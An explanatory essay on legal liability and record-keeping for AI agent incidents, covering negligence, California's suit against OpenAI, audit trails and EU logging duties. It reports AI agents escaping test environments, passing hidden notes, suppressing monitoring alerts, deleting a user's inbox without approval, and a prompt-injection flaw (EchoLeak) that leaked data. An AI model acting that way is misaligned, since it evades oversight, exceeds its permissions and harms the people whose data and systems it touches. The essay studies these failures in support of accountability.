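What people knew can still matter a great deal. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "knowing the danger of ChatGPT" and wants its chief executive, Sam Altman, held personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product liability counts as the most consequential of the ten, because a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

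### How a warning changes what counts as careless

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A precaution costs *B*, and without it there is a probability *P* of a loss of size *L*. Skipping the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that checking the expenses agent's notes every week would cost a company $2,000 a year and prevent a $100,000 loss from improper claims. If the company has reason to put the chance of that loss at 1% a year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, and skipping the checks is reasonable. Then an auditor warns a manager that the agent's claims keep missing the Friday sample. If the warning gives the company reason to raise its estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, and skipping the checks is careless. Whether the company was careless therefore depends on when the manager was warned, not on why the agent filed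 on Mondays.

Courts ask what people should have known as well as what they did know. A warning in an AI agent's memory shows only that the agent stored it. To show that a manager knew about the warning, an investigator needs evidence that the manager opened the note or received an alert about it. Without that evidence, the investigator has to argue that a reasonable company would have checked the agent's memory.

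| Record | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts and memory files | What people told the agent to do or avoid | Whether the instruction was still in context when the agent acted |
| Stored warnings, with a list of who opened them | What people knew, and when | Whether they understood the risk |
| Approvals | Who accepted a risk, and on what terms | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
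| The operator's edits | Who changed the agent's aims or limits | Changes made outside the logged tools |
| Software version and default settings | Whether the product had the alleged defect | Whether the defect caused the harm |

The same record can clear one party and implicate another, as in the case of the deleted inbox. Summer Yue's order to wait for approval is good evidence that she didn't authorise the deletions. If the transcript confirmed that compaction had dropped her order, it would also support a claim that the software was defective, even if the agent was only trying to tidy up.

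### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state therefore doesn't need to settle whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer, since courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would happen.

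The state makes its factual claims on "information and belief", meaning it has reason to think they are true but may not yet be able to prove them. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has found any of them to be true. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

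#### What the state would have to prove

The suit relies on two areas of California law. The first is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state would have to show that OpenAI's testing was such an interference and that OpenAI helped cause it. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company harms that company rather than the public. That is presumably one reason the complaint also describes intrusions into other websites and government databases, and the risk to anything connected to the internet.

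The second is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For the claim about misleading assurances, the state would have to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

| California's allegation | What OpenAI or others have disclosed | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | On 27 June staff linked an alert to the agents' message board and let the run continue | Alerts, on-call messages and a list of who read them |
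| The attack was foreseeable | Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May | Risk assessments, and approvals for testing without safeguards |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring were misleading | The system that monitors written reasoning was not running during the attack | Dated public statements, compared with the monitoring in force |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI | A full list of incidents, with the date OpenAI discovered each one |

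The on-call messages could show whether OpenAI ignored the danger or missed it. OpenAI ignored a danger its staff had recognised if a message described the board as a way out of the test environment and recommended doing nothing, but missed it if the message treated the board as a harmless curiosity. OpenAI's own account fits the second case better, but the messages would be stronger evidence than anything the company wrote after the attack.

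The complaint gives 80 as the number of times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, while the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls them "cyber incidents". An agent can escape its limits without attacking anyone, so the two descriptions may not cover the same events.

According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The disclosure supports the state's argument that the danger continues, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in July unless older records show that someone had noticed the problem by then.

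According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up its profits from the practices, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. Fines for eighty violations would total only $200,000, but the total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a violation.

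### Recording approvals as well as actions

A log of what agents did would not show who allowed OpenAI's tests to run without the usual safeguards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording people's decisions in the same time-ordered log as technical events. These decisions can be approvals, waivers of normal controls, or attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the systems covered, any limits and the supporting documents.

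One of their examples is an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version the customer used, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and experiment records. With a shared log, investigators could filter the entries by model and date. The rules for high-risk systems could also require an approval before any entry that marks a deployment as complete.

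Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source audit trail in Python, which links its entries with hashes. This shows that such a trail is workable, but not that it makes organisations more accountable. They suggest field experiments to test whether having a log changes behaviour. They accept that an audit trail shows the order of events and "not causal explanation".

An agent's memory complicates this scheme. Ojewale and colleagues treat prompts and search indexes as versioned parts of a system, so each change has a date and an author. But an agent that writes its own notes can change its behaviour every day without anyone's approval. If a manager approved the expenses agent on 1 March and it saved the note about Friday samples on 3 March, the system in use was no longer the one the manager had approved. The manager could instead approve rules about what the agent may store, and the log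 could record which version of its memory was active for each claim.

### What incident investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies possible causes of an incident, then the records that could help test for them. It divides the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and include planted instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to describe observable flaws, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

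Under one proposal, investigators would receive three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The public incident report would contain a redacted version. The developer and the organisation using the agent would keep the complete inputs and outputs for investigators, along with the exact model version, random seeds and other settings needed to reconstruct the incident. Severe cases could justify access to the model itself.

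Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. They could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for its user's request, or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. The difference would matter to engineers choosing a fix, but a customer suing over leaked data might need to prove only that Microsoft failed to block a foreseeable attack.

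The framework's table of evidence links outside information, such as web pages, to contextual factors but not to cognitive errors. Yet to show that an agent overlooked a warning, an investigator must first show that the warning was in its context. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to retain a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with each call to an outside service. Because that description is an interpretation of the agent's purpose, written by a company that may be at fault, it should identify who wrote it and be kept separate from the record of the call.

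Activity logs can also omit an event that determines who was responsible. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a web browser. The logs of one session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs from high-risk AI systems, even if nothing has gone wrong. These systems include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

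- **Article 12** requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events are those relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the product after its release, and to monitoring its operation.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
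- **Article 26** places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.

Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. According to Ojewale and colleagues, Article 12 is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider designed the system for, not the agent's own aim in a particular action.

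None of the three articles mentions an agent's memory. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The list includes the database the system searched and the input data that produced a match, which comes close to logging a memory read and its result. For other systems, the Act gives only the general purposes of logging.

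Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants retrieves a note saying that one of them once sued an employer. A record of that retrieval would help identify a risk of unfair treatment, so there is a good argument that Article 12 covers it. A provider could reply that logging the final ranking is enough, and the article's wording doesn't settle the question. The article doesn't require a record of why the agent retrieved the note.

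The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the rules will not cover many agents. An assistant that only files expense claims is probably not high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so these duties might not have covered the runs behind the Hugging Face attack.

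The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that logged very little could satisfy that wording with an account that contained very little detail.

### The company that holds the evidence

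Developers have the fullest records of their own failures, but Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but on terms the company had agreed to. California alleges that its subpoenas to OpenAI produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, METR, which has no legal powers, saw more of the agents' behaviour than California did with its subpoenas. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

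Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September a coalition of 25 attorneys general, including California's, urged Congress to create government-led investigations with "direct access to books and records" and public findings. Direct access would stop a company from choosing which transcripts count as relevant. But Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse what they obtain.

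An agent's own explanation creates a similar conflict when a company offers it as evidence. A developer facing a lawsuit might cite a passage in which its model wrote that the target was simulated, while the victim might cite a later apology as a confession. Anthropic's reruns and the deleted inbox give good reasons to doubt both. A log should store such passages as text the model produced at a certain time, without copying them into a field labelled "reason". British ministers didn't trust the reasons police officers typed into access logs, and a company should not get more credit for an explanation its own software generated.

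### Keeping records and deleting them

People may have a right to make a company delete notes that an investigator wants. EU data protection law lets them ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions that include data the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. If the expenses agent had stored a note about an employee's medical travel, the company could remove it from the agent's memory at once so that it couldn't affect later actions. The company would decide separately whether to keep a restricted copy as evidence, and without a dispute or a legal duty it would have little justification for keeping one.

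Short retention periods work badly for memory. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an investigation begins or when the agent does riskier work, such as managing money. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that default, if someone plants a note in January and the agent first acts on it in June, the log showing the note's source will have been deleted in February, before anyone had a reason to keep it longer. Records of a memory's source should therefore be kept at least as long as the memory itself. Some approved customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

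#### The case for logging less

A complete log of an agent's memory can contain bank details, medical information and private messages. This makes it attractive to thieves, and an employer could use it to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring metadata over raw text, removing sensitive content, and logging every access to the log itself.

Keeping only metadata is more useful for accountability than for research into intent. A named and dated approval can show who accepted a risk without revealing any user's conversation. But rerunning the agent to test why it acted requires the exact text that the model received. A company that keeps only metadata may therefore have enough records to show that it was careless, but not enough to find out why its agent acted.

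Companies also have a less admirable reason to log little, which is that a stored warning can later prove they knew of a danger. Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough records. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create it. A legal duty to log would remove this advantage of keeping few records. It would also help careful companies, which could use the records to show what they had checked and when.

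Staff who expect a lawyer to read their incident notes may write less in them, so more logging doesn't guarantee more candour. Investigators of AI incidents could protect interviews and voluntary reports, as aviation investigators do with cockpit recordings, while leaving approvals and operation logs available to courts. If they protected everything, victims of an incident would have no way to prove their case.
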